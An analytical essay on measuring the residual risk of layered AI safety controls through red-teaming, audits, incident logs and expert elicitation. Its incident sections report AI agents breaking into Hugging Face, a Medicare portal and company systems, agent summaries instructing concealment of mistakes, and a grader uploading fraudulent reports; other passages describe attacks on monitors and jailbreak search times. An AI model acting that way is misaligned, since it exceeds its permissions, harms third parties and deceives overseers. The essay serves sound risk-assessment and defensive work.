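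Trajectory Labs ran the same scenarios on OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol, and more attacks succeeded. The published percentages correspond to 137 successes in 720 attempts when the agent had full access, and 42 successes when a second model reviewed its actions. The review therefore prevented about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, although OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer. To measure one layer by red teaming, a company needs attacks that succeed without that layer.

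### Find, fix and retest

Apollo Research's two-week test of the auto mode classifier is a better model for a company that wants to know whether a repair worked. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of its successful attacks, with recommendations. Anthropic then changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo retested the changed classifier with attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

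Keeping some attacks secret matters because a developer can block every attack it has been shown without making the control better at stopping others. Here the improvement carried over to the secret attacks. The overall miss rates, 12% before the repair and 7% after it, don't apply to real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses. Anthropic describes the attacks as more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

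The repair also introduced new misses. Among the unseen attacks, the new version caught half of those the old one had missed but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the new one would miss nearly 8%. At the same rates, the repair would raise the miss rate for any kind of attack that the old version missed less than about 4% of the time. A company should therefore retest the cases its control already caught as well as those it missed.

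Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no miss rates, so the 12% and 7% come only from Anthropic's account. Neither company gives the number of attacks, which is needed to calculate a confidence interval. Apollo also asks whether a monitor should step in when an agent introduces a risky change or only when the agent runs or publishes it. The answer affects any miss rate, because a monitor that allows the change but blocks its publication has missed the attack under the first rule and caught it under the second.

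### Estimating what two teams did not find

A list of red-team findings doesn't show how many failures remain. Capture–recapture estimates that number from the overlap between two independent searches. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains that biologists developed the method to count animals. They catch and tag some animals, release them, and later catch a second group. If many in the second group have tags, the population is probably small.

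Suppose two teams attack the company's stack separately. Team A finds 20 distinct kinds of failure and team B finds 15, including 10 that team A also found. Team B has found half of team A's list, so the method assumes that it has found half of all the failures. The estimated total is therefore 30:

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together the teams have found 25 kinds of failure, so an estimated five remain. If they had found only five in common, the estimated total would be 60, with 30 still to find.

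The formula fails if the lists don't overlap, because it then divides by zero. Chapman's version avoids this by adding one to each count and subtracting one from the result. It gives 21 × 16 / 11 − 1, or about 29.5, for the two teams. But because it always gives an answer, it can hide a lack of evidence. If one reviewer finds nothing, it returns the other's count as the total. *Context Engineering* (2026) applies it to a review in which one reviewer found no defects and the other found 12. The estimated total is 12, which implies that none remain.

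The estimate assumes that the teams work independently. If both start from the same public list of attacks, they will find many of the same failures, and the estimate will be too low. If they deliberately search different parts of the system, it will be too high. The estimate also assumes that the company doesn't repair team A's findings before team B starts, and that the teams use a common rule for deciding when two findings are the same failure.

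The simple formula also assumes that all failures are equally easy to find. Suppose the stack has 100 kinds of failure. Ten are easy, and each team has a 90% chance of finding each of them. The other 90 are hard, and each team has a 10% chance of finding each of those. On average, each team finds 18 failures, and nine are on both lists. The formula then gives an estimated total of 36. Since the teams have found 27 different failures between them, the company would believe that nine remained, when the true number is 73. Variation in difficulty also made independently developed programs fail together in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

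*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the method that allow for differences between failures, between testers or both. These versions require more testers. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates in software inspection.

Even an accurate count of remaining failures does not give the miss rate, which also depends on how often each failure occurs. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) point out in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* that ten defects behind an obscure menu threaten fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. They propose estimating the probability that a user encounters an undiscovered defect as s/n, where n is the number of user reports and s is the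 number of defects reported exactly once.

Suppose the company has a random sample of 200 harmful outputs from live use and sorts them by kind of failure. If six kinds appear only once, there is an estimated 3% chance that the next harmful output will be of a new kind. The same calculation on a red team's successful attacks would estimate the chance that the team's next success reveals a new kind of failure. This could help the company decide when to stop paying for tests, but it wouldn't describe the failures users encounter.

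The estimate s/n is an upper bound only on average, although Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call it an upper bound. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, it averaged 29%, slightly above the true 28%, but it was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of the runs. A committee should therefore not treat it as a 95% limit.

### Measuring the effort an attack takes

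When testers nearly always succeed eventually, the time they need may be more informative than their success rate. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that the institute had found a "universal jailbreak", an attack that works across a range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested. For two leading models released six months apart, the time experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to over 7 hours.

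The success rate would not show this improvement, since the testers defeated both models. But the institute also found that safeguards vary widely between companies and between kinds of request. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by the leader of the institute's red team, gives times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, May 2026) reported that the team had taken about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. This can't be compared directly with the 7 hours, because the kind of request and the model were both different.

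One search is also a very small sample. If testers find attacks at a constant average rate, a search that took 7 hours is consistent with an average search time between about 2 and 280 hours. Search times for two equally difficult systems would differ by a factor of 40 or more about 5% of the time. The institute has other evidence that the second model was harder to attack, because its testers had to develop a new jailbreak for it but could use a publicly known weakness against the first. A company could reduce the uncertainty by having several teams search separately and reporting all their times, including those of teams that found nothing.

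Automated red teams can measure effort in computing time. For the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI reports over 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU-hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks. For Astra it reports about 200,000, but this covers only one part of the testing and leaves out the computing used by the attacking models. OpenAI also says its attackers have become more efficient, so the lower figure doesn't show that Astra received less testing.

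Red-team results also depend on the testers' access. OpenAI's internal testers could read Astra's reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies, which gave them an advantage over outside attackers. Four private firms could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, and they found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI doesn't say how many hours the firms worked, so a reader can't tell how strong this evidence is.

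To estimate residual risk from the effort a successful attack takes, a company would also need to know how many attackers will try and how long they will persist, which usually requires expert estimates. Without that information, it can still report the hours worked, the testers' access, the kinds of harm they attempted and when they first succeeded. The effort figure can quickly become outdated, because once someone publishes an attack that took seven hours to find, the next attacker may need only minutes to use it.

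## Evidence from live use and incident records

Live traffic contains the real mix of accidents, ordinary users and attackers, which tests can only imitate. But until somebody finds a harmful output that got past every layer, the company's logs list it as "released", the same as a harmless one. In the running example, the company's dashboard would look the same in a month when 2 harmful outputs get through as in a month when 55 do.

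Controls leave a record of what they stop. Anthropic reports that its auto mode classifier has blocked at least one action in about 10% of coding sessions at the software company Gusto since mid-May, and calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". Some of those blocks may be false alarms, and the 10% doesn't measure how many harmful actions the classifier allowed. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide to a tool that watches AI agents at work, warns that a flag means only that someone should review the agent's actions, and that the tool can miss problems.

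### Verification bias

Suppose a guardrail stops 1,000 of the 2,000 harmful outputs produced each month, a miss rate of 50%, along with about 20,000 harmless ones. Staff review only the outputs it stopped and confirm that 1,000 were harmful. Because they don't know about the other 1,000, they calculate a miss rate of zero.

This error is called verification bias. It is well known in medicine, where patients who test negative seldom get the more thorough examination that could prove the result wrong.

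Checking a sample of released outputs solves the problem only if the analyst weights the results correctly. If staff also check a random 1% of the outputs the guardrail passed, they should find about 10 of the 1,000 it missed.

| What staff check (invented figures) | Harmful outputs caught | Harmful outputs missed | Calculated miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped outputs only | 1,000 | None known | 0% |
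| Also 1% of passed outputs, unweighted | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Also 1% of passed outputs, each counted 100 times | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

User complaints are biased too. A customer who gets dangerous medical advice may not recognise it as dangerous, and a fraudster who gets a convincing scam letter has no reason to complain.

### Random audits of released outputs

The company could have people check a random sample of the outputs the stack releases. If they read 3,000 outputs and there were no controls, they should expect to find three harmful ones, and they would find none about 5% of the time. A clean audit of this size is therefore only just enough to distinguish working controls from no controls at 95% confidence.

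| Random outputs audited, none harmful | Upper limit on harmful outputs released per month | Risk-reduction factor supported |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2,000 | 1 |
| 30,000 | 200 | 10 |
| 300,000 | 20 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 2 | 1,000 |

The last column also assumes that the system really produces 2,000 harmful outputs a month before the controls act.

To support the slide's "2 in 2,000,000", auditors would have to read about 3 million outputs, or a month and a half of traffic, and find no harmful ones. At 30 seconds each, the reading would take 25,000 hours. Even if the slide were right, the audit would probably fail, because 3 million outputs would contain three harmful ones on average.

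A smaller audit can still rule out a particular alternative. In the earlier example with very hard cases, 55 harmful outputs get through each month. An audit of about 109,000 outputs that found no harmful ones would rule out that rate at 95% confidence. If the slide is right, the audit has about a 90% chance of finding none.

These sample sizes assume that the auditors recognise every harmful output. If they miss 20%, the company needs to audit 25% more outputs. They may miss many more, since harmful outputs are much rarer here than the targets were in the laboratory studies of rare targets.

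A language model could read all the traffic cheaply, but the company would have to correct the model's counts, and the model might be misled by the same excuses that misled the controls. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. In its investigation, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used similar models to analyse the agents' logs. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief scientist calls the analysis "very credulous", because the agents' own reasoning often swayed its conclusions.

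### Checking suspicious outputs more often

Stratified sampling can reduce the amount of checking needed. The company divides its traffic into groups by how suspicious each output looks, checks a larger share of the more suspicious groups, and weights each group's result by the group's size.

In the earlier example of estimating the base rate, the judge flags 21,580 outputs a month, of which 1,600 are harmful, and passes 400 harmful outputs among almost two million others. Estimating the total number of harmful outputs to within 1,000 takes about 15,400 labels with simple random sampling. Sampling flagged and passed outputs separately takes about 4,400 labels, with about 730 for flagged outputs and 3,650 for passed ones. The 4,400 figure is only a rough guide, because about half the time the passed sample would contain no harmful outputs, and the estimate would then leave out the 400 that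 the judge missed.

Stratification reduces the number of outputs to audit even further if the company is willing to skip the less suspicious ones. Suppose the judge also scores each released output, and 80% of the harmful ones are among the 20,000 a month with the most suspicious scores. A clean audit of 37,500 outputs from that group, just under two months' worth, would support the slide's figure of 2 harmful outputs a month. Random sampling would require 3 million, 80 times as many.

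But this limit depends on the 80% figure. If the group contains only 20% of the harmful outputs, the same audit supports a limit of 8 a month. The company could estimate the share by scoring its past misses, but it knows only about the misses that somebody found, and those may be more suspicious than the rest.

Sampling both groups avoids the assumption but brings back much of the auditing work. Suppose auditors check 3,000 outputs from each group and find six harmful ones in the suspicious group and none in the other. The best estimate is 40 harmful outputs a month, all in the suspicious group. However, the other group has 1,980,000 outputs, and it could contain almost 2,000 harmful ones even though the auditors found none in their sample. Finding just one there would have added 660 to the estimate.

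Signals of trouble in real traffic can be weak. OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood worsens are about twice as likely to violate its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. If such conversations made up 10% of traffic, they would contain only about 18% of the violations. Reviewing these conversations first is a sensible way to find examples, but doing only that would miss most violations.

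### Flagged sessions in Claude Code

Anthropic has published a comparison from live use of Claude Code. Anthropic used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, and only from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was, and from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database.

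Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found that the two rates differed at every severity level it tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not rates of harm across all sessions. Anthropic doesn't say what share of sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode. Suppose it flagged 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then appear in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions per 100,000, so auto mode would have the higher rate despite its lower percentage. This would happen whenever the pipeline flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Blocked attempts might create such a gap if they trigger flags, for instance, but Anthropic doesn't say what triggers them.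 Both percentages also exclude harmful sessions that the pipeline missed.

Auto mode was also not yet the default, so users chose their mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work. Claude works longer without interruption in auto mode, which gives it more opportunities to do harm and could bias the comparison against that mode.

The grader also makes errors. If it wrongly gave 2% of harmless sessions a severity of 7 or more, most of the 2.4% would be false alarms, but the true ratio between the modes would be larger than the measured one. Anthropic gives neither the grader's error rates nor the number of sessions, so readers can't calculate an interval.

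If the grader is right about even some of the sessions, the comparison is still useful evidence that serious unrequested harm occurs under both kinds of control. But even with perfect data, 6.3 divided by 2.4 would compare one control with another, so it is not a risk-reduction factor. The slide's factor compares the controls with having no controls.

### Incident databases

When a company has no live data of its own, its analyst may use public records of AI incidents, such as the AI Incident Database. Each entry gives the date, the number of news or other reports, the AI system involved and the alleged developers, deployers and victims. For example, entry 1228 covers a March 2025 data breach involving ChatGPT that affected applicants to a housing programme in New South Wales. The state agency disclosed the breach in October.

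The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically collects and classifies news about AI incidents and hazards. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm. The monitor's entry *Anthropic Introduces Claude Code 'Auto Mode' with Safety Guardrails* (2026) classifies the launch of auto mode as a hazard, although the coverage reported no harm. Another entry, *OpenAI Uncovers and Controls Harmful 'Personas' in AI Models* (2025), is about a research finding. An analyst who counted every entry as a harm would therefore include a new safety feature and a research finding.

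Neither source records how many times people used the same systems without an incident. Without that denominator, a rising incident count could mean that controls are getting worse, that more people are using AI or that journalists are paying more attention. Comparing the two lists, as one might compare two red teams' findings, wouldn't give a reliable total, because both lists depend heavily on the same news coverage.

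Developers' own incident reports have the same limitation. When OpenAI published six cases of misbehaviour in September 2026, it cautioned that they "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI gave a rate for one case, which involved the summaries its agents write so that they can continue their work later. Some of these summaries contained instructions to hide mistakes. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, OpenAI detected this in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.27% of those for GPT-6 Astra. An analyst can compare these percentages if the monitoring worked equally well on both models, but they come from training and don't measure how often the problem occurs in live use.

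The number of recorded incidents also depends on who reports them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, most of them probably from real use. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. METR included only cases that the documents described in enough detail, so a developer that publishes more detail will have more entries. The counts therefore don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's.

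Some developers decide that an event doesn't need to be disclosed. OpenAI knew its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki but didn't disclose it until Reuters reported it, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI said the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It has since published reporting criteria in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, but the framework is voluntary.

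### Three incidents that came to light late

Three cases from 2026 show how long an incident can remain unknown, even to companies with extensive logs.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Government emailed 10 September, public 24 September |
| Anthropic models in three organisations' systems | From April | Late July, according to the testing firm | Public 30 July |
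| Google's Gemini in three companies' systems | May | Late July | Public 18 September |

In the Australian case, OpenAI had asked an internal model to research spending on medicines. The model found a way to run commands on a server belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and read non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, and emailed the agency responsible for Medicare 29 days later. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it after almost 36 hours.

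IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) explains that OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to review earlier activity. Australian government systems also failed to detect the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the prime minister as saying that an investigation will examine why.

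The Anthropic and Google breaches happened during tests by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking skills. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the Anthropic breaches dated back to April. In Google's case, Gemini guessed a password or used credentials it found online to enter real companies' systems, which it misidentified as part of the test. Irregular says it notified all the affected AI developers in late July, according to Business Standard's *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Google confirmed the breaches only after The Wall Street Journal reported them in September. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google had considered public disclosure unnecessary.

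Irregular also confirmed that the same issue caused breaches by OpenAI's and Meta's models, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. A database might list the four developers' incidents separately, but they weren't independent failures because they had a common cause at a shared supplier.

All three cases happened in training or testing, and the OpenAI model lacked some of the safeguards used in public products, so they can't be used to estimate the miss rate of a deployed stack. But similar delays in discovery would distort any company's incident log. Suppose 55 harmful outputs get through each month, and the company eventually learns of 11 of them, each three months after it happened. At the end of December, its log will contain 11 incidents for each month from January to September and none for October to December. A committee might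 conclude that the controls had improved in October. The company can avoid this mistake by recording when each incident happened and when staff discovered it, and by comparing months only on incidents discovered within the same length of time after they happened.

A retrospective review can also create a false peak. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. OpenAI's models may have behaved worse in those months, or reviewers may have examined those months more closely.

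### Checking a headline factor against incidents

Confirmed incidents give a lower bound on the number of failures. If there were 2,000 harmful outputs before the controls in one month and the company confirms that 10 got through, the risk-reduction factor for that month was at most 200.

Dividing a lower bound on incidents by the amount of traffic can understate the failure rate. OpenAI's 19 published incidents are a lower bound because OpenAI doesn't claim to have published every case and could count only the failures it recognised. Its review covered "billions" of runs, so the division would give a misleadingly low rate of less than one in 50 million.

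Incidents can also reveal kinds of failure that the calculation leaves out. In one case Forlini describes, an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about its evaluation findings. The slide includes a miss rate for a judge that makes mistakes, but doesn't account for a judge that takes harmful actions itself. It also leaves out errors by outside suppliers, such as the one behind the Irregular breaches. An analyst who finds such a case should add the missing failure to the model, even without knowing how often it occurs.

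The most direct use of an incident log is to compare its count with the number of incidents the headline factor predicts. Two harmful outputs a month, the slide's figure, would be 24 a year. If people report one in ten, the log should contain two or three. In the example with very hard cases, about 660 would get through in a year, and at the same reporting rate the log should contain about 66.

The company probably doesn't know what share of harm people report, but it can still test the slide by assuming they report all of it. If the slide is right and failures are independent, the chance of 40 or more harmful outputs getting through in a year is about 0.2%. A log with 40 confirmed cases is therefore strong evidence against the claimed thousandfold reduction. If many of the 40 came from a single outage, the company should look for the cause before revising the layers' miss rates, but the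 slide's total would still have been wrong for that year.

A short log is much weaker evidence for the slide's figure. Two confirmed cases in a year are about what that figure implies if people report one harmful output in ten, but the company would also see two if 660 harmful outputs got through and people reported one in 330.

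## Expert estimates and risk models where data are missing

Testing and monitoring leave some quantities unmeasured. A company that launches its product next month has no live traffic to audit, and tests cannot measure how many people will try to attack the product or how much loss each harmful output will cause. Unless someone estimates these quantities, the risk committee has to decide without them.

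### The case for estimating anyway

If the committee approves the launch without estimating the risk, it still accepts some level of risk. Douglas Hubbard, a consultant who writes about measuring risk, argues that a rough range is better than no number because the alternative is an unstated guess that nobody can check.

Estimating risk in numbers also makes disagreements easier to see. Two committee members may agree that residual risk is "low" when one has 2 harmful outputs a month in mind and the other has 55. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, argue for publishing uncertain estimates partly because experts can then see exactly where they disagree. They also criticise the common practice of adding safeguards once an AI model passes a capability threshold, because it doesn't show how much the safeguards reduce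 risk.

A company can update an estimate when it gets new evidence. Suppose the analyst considers three joint miss rates from earlier examples and gives each the same probability. The company then tests the whole stack on 100 harmful cases, and none gets through.

| Joint miss rate (invented example) | Harmful outputs per month | Probability before the test | Chance of no misses in 100 cases | Probability after the test |
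|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 33% | 90% | 60% |
| 0.6% | 12 | 33% | 55% | 36% |
| 2.8% | 55 | 33% | 6% | 4% |

The expected number of harmful outputs falls from 23 a month to about 8. Suppose also that each harmful output costs $5,000, and that an extra control costing $50,000 a month would halve their number. Before the test, the control is worth buying because it would save an expected $57,500 a month. After the test, it is not worth buying because it would save only about $19,000. The test changes the decision even though, on its own, it supports no more than a 34-fold reduction at 95% confidence.

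Factor Analysis of Information Risk, or FAIR, is a widely used method for breaking such estimates into parts. It divides annual loss into how often losses occur and how much each one costs, then divides the frequency into the number of attempts and the probability that an attempt succeeds. In the running example, the 2,000 harmful outputs a month correspond to the attempts, and the joint miss rate is the probability of success. Analysts usually give each factor a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum, and combine these ranges by simulation. They still have to find these values themselves, because FAIR only defines the quantities to estimate.

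### The case against

The analyst invented the three starting probabilities. Another analyst who initially put 90% on the worst case and 5% on each of the others would, after the same test, still expect 27 harmful outputs per month and would buy the control. Both calculations produce a dollar figure, and a reader who sees only the figure can't tell how much of it comes from the test. Simulation can make this problem worse, because ten thousand draws from invented ranges produce a smooth curve with precise percentiles but add no information to the ranges.

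The model may also omit the main way the controls fail. None of the three scenarios includes the faulty release described earlier, which lets through 67 harmful outputs in one day, more than the worst scenario allows in a month. Widening the ranges for the layers might not help, because the model leaves this event out. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't cover kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. They add that people struggle to estimate extreme losses intuitively, although rare catastrophes may account for much of the expected harm.

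These objections rule out presenting an estimate as a measurement. They are weaker when a company states its assumptions and uses the estimate to choose its next step. In this example, the two analysts can see that they disagree only about the starting probabilities, and that a larger test would bring their answers closer together.

### Structured elicitation

Structured elicitation is a fixed procedure for getting estimates from experts. Murray and colleagues use a version called IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate".

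The organiser first writes a question that everyone will read the same way, such as "Of 100 harmful outputs that the guardrail and the judge have both missed, how many would the reviewer approve?" rather than the vaguer "How reliable is the reviewer?" The answer is an estimate of the reviewer's conditional miss rate, so the calculation doesn't depend on the controls failing independently. Murray and colleagues similarly ask how likely each step of a cyberattack is to succeed if the previous step has succeeded.

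Each expert then answers alone, so that the most senior or confident person doesn't set the answer for everyone. The expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and a percentage confidence that the truth lies within the range, along with reasons. Next, a facilitator leads a discussion of the answers to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings. The experts don't have to agree, and each gives a second private estimate afterwards.

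The organiser combines the final estimates mathematically, and the result depends on the method. Suppose two experts accept the guardrail's 10% miss rate. One thinks the judge misses 20% of what reaches it and the reviewer 5%, which gives 2 harmful outputs a month. The other thinks the judge misses 60% and the reviewer 50%, which gives 60 a month. Averaging the experts' estimates for each layer before multiplying gives 22 a month, while averaging their two totals gives 31. The first method leaves out the fact that the same expert is pessimistic about both layers. Murray and colleagues avoid this by drawing all the values in each simulated case from one expert.

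Roger Cooke's classical model also tests the experts. They answer extra questions to which only the organiser knows the answers, usually by giving three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The organiser scores how often the truth falls where they said it would and how narrow their ranges are. Experts who do well on both get more weight, and those who do badly on the first may get none. For example, if only 5 of 10 true answers fall within an expert's 90% ranges, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, because accurate ranges would do this badly about once in 600 tests. An expert who always answered "0 to 100%" would get little weight because that range, though always correct, is too wide to be informative.

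Experts scored this way usually give ranges that are too narrow. In Cooke's comparisons, weighting experts by their scores generally works better than taking a simple average, although the advantage shrinks on questions that weren't used to set the weights. Most of this evidence comes from other fields, so it may not apply to AI controls. A company could write its own scoring questions using test results its experts haven't seen, such as the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers approved.

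### How far apart the experts were

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to create working malware with a language model's help. The experts were told that the chance without a model was 25%, and were shown the hardest hacking exercise the model could solve. The table shows their answers for an exercise that had taken the fastest human team about four hours.

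| Discussion group | First estimates | Estimates after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| A (three experts) | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
| B (two experts) | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |

Within each group, the estimates converged, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. Group A thought that a model with this ability would greatly help low-skilled criminals. Group B thought that isolated exercises have little to do with the messy work of building real malware. If SaferAI had assembled only one group, the experts would have appeared to agree. A company that can recruit enough experts should therefore run two separate panels.

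Discussion did seem to correct one misunderstanding. On the easiest exercise, one expert first answered 75% and then 30%, while everyone else's final answer was between 25.5% and 29%. The pilot had other weaknesses, including a limit of 15 minutes per exercise. Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimates from one exercise to the next because the exercises came in order of difficulty.

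The later study by Murray and colleagues covers nine kinds of cyberattack, but human experts gave estimates for only one, ransomware attacks on small businesses. The researchers approached 43 experts and nine took part. To answer in full, each expert would have to give 50 best guesses, each with a range, which helps explain why few accepted.

Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts were hardly less certain when their guesses were far from the average. These correlations don't show who was right, since the whole group could have been wrong. The experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their combined estimate of total risk was so skewed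 that its mean was above the 75th percentile, so a committee that saw only the mean would see a figure that the experts, taken together, considered less than 25% likely to be reached.

For the other eight attacks, a language model simulated five cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware attack, its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the model's. In two of the other scenarios, the estimated risk fell when attackers used current AI. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's narrow, symmetrical ranges, which left out the extreme values that had raised the average in the estimates without AI. A range that is too narrow can therefore understate both the expected loss and its uncertainty.

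Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their models also assume that attackers can get past an AI system's safeguards. They suggest that future versions could multiply the result by the probability of getting past the safeguards, but a company with untested controls doesn't know that probability.

### What process engineers require before they multiply

Layer-of-protection analysis, the method used in the fuel-tank studies described earlier, also multiplies rough failure rates, usually rounded to powers of ten. Analysts consider one cause and one consequence at a time, such as a faulty gauge that leads to an overflow. They use the method to decide whether the site needs another safeguard, and a rough answer is often enough for that.

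Unlike the invented slide, the method has a rule that a safeguard counts only if it is independent of the original cause and of the other safeguards, is specifically able to prevent the consequence, and is auditable, meaning that people can test it and inspect the records. Analysts also normally require a safeguard to reduce the risk at least tenfold.

An alarm and the operator who responds to it count as one safeguard, because neither prevents an overflow without the other. The same is true of a judge and a reviewer who sees only the outputs the judge flags. With the slide's rates, they stop 76% of the harmful outputs that reach them (80% × 95%), short of the 90% needed for a tenfold reduction, so the pair would earn no credit. Only the guardrail would count, and the credited factor would be 10 instead of 1,000. Even a factor of 10 would require test results to support the guardrail's 10%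 miss rate.

Few AI layers could be shown to be independent. Even the test of Yang's rule layer was too small to confirm that the layer is independent, and a reviewer who sees the judge's verdict isn't independent of the judge.

A shared fault limits what extra layers can achieve, as in the earlier beta-factor calculation. *SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026) derives a similar limit for AI detectors. If a fault can make every layer miss a certain share of harmful cases, adding layers can't guarantee a joint miss rate below that share. The slide's three rates already multiply to 0.1%, so its claim makes no allowance for a shared fault. Even if the layers were otherwise perfect, a total outage of 43 minutes in a 30-day month would account for the whole 0.1%. Eslamimehr recommends estimating the share from red-team exercises, but the experiment in *SAGE* compares the answers of different language models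 and gives no value for it.

AI layers vary in how specific they are. A list of forbidden commands blocks only those commands, whereas a judge told to stop anything harmful may catch most data leaks but miss most unauthorised deletions. A company could handle this as process engineers do, by making a separate calculation for each kind of harm.

Auditability is the easiest condition to meet. Software can log every verdict, and seeded tests can check the reviewers. But an audit applies only to the version tested, so the company also has to check which model gave each verdict. Process engineers developed their method for accidents, and an attacker who looks for a case that every layer misses can defeat layers that pass all these checks.

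### Turning test attacks into money

In *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings (2025) combine test results with estimated losses. They built a question-answering system that searches a store of invented names and social security numbers, and attacked it with an automated tool. They then repeated the attacks with each of three controls: access control, redaction of personal data, and an output filter built with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails. The table shows how many attacks of three kinds succeeded. The expected losses also include two less costly kinds of attack.

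| Control | Personal data leaks (50 attempts) | Instructions hidden in retrieved text (160) | Direct prompt injections (500) | Expected loss | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 160 | 500 | $313,712 | – |
| Access control | 0 | 18 | 0 | $18,966 | 9.83 |
| Redaction | 0 | 160 | 500 | $134,425 | 5.97 |
| NeMo Guardrails | 50 | 160 | 500 | $312,256 | 0.05 |

Only the attack counts are measurements. To calculate the return, Moulton and colleagues divided the fall in expected loss by an assumed cost of $30,000 a year for every control. But the losses are for one attack of each kind, and they didn't estimate how often attacks happen. Access control's return of $9.83 per dollar spent is therefore an annual return only if each kind of attack happens once a year. If each happened once in ten years, access control would lose money, returning 98 cents per dollar spent.

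The size of each loss is another assumption. For a leak of personal data, Moulton and colleagues use a minimum of $5,000, a most likely value of $50,000 and a maximum of $500,000, based on a published report on data breaches. The mean of their distribution is the simple average of these three numbers, $185,000, and 90% of it comes from the maximum. Halving the maximum would cut the expected loss from a leak by 45%.

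The return of 0.05 for NeMo Guardrails appears to be simulation noise. Attacks of every kind succeeded at least as often with the filter as without it, and slightly more often in one of the two categories not shown. Calculating the expected losses directly from the attack counts gives a return just below zero.

The result for access control is also less impressive than it looks, because Moulton and colleagues simulated the control by making the personal data unavailable to every request, which made leaks from the store impossible. In a real system, authorised users would still need the data, and the control would have to tell them apart from attackers. The experiment didn't measure how often the control would confuse the two, or how much useful work it would block.

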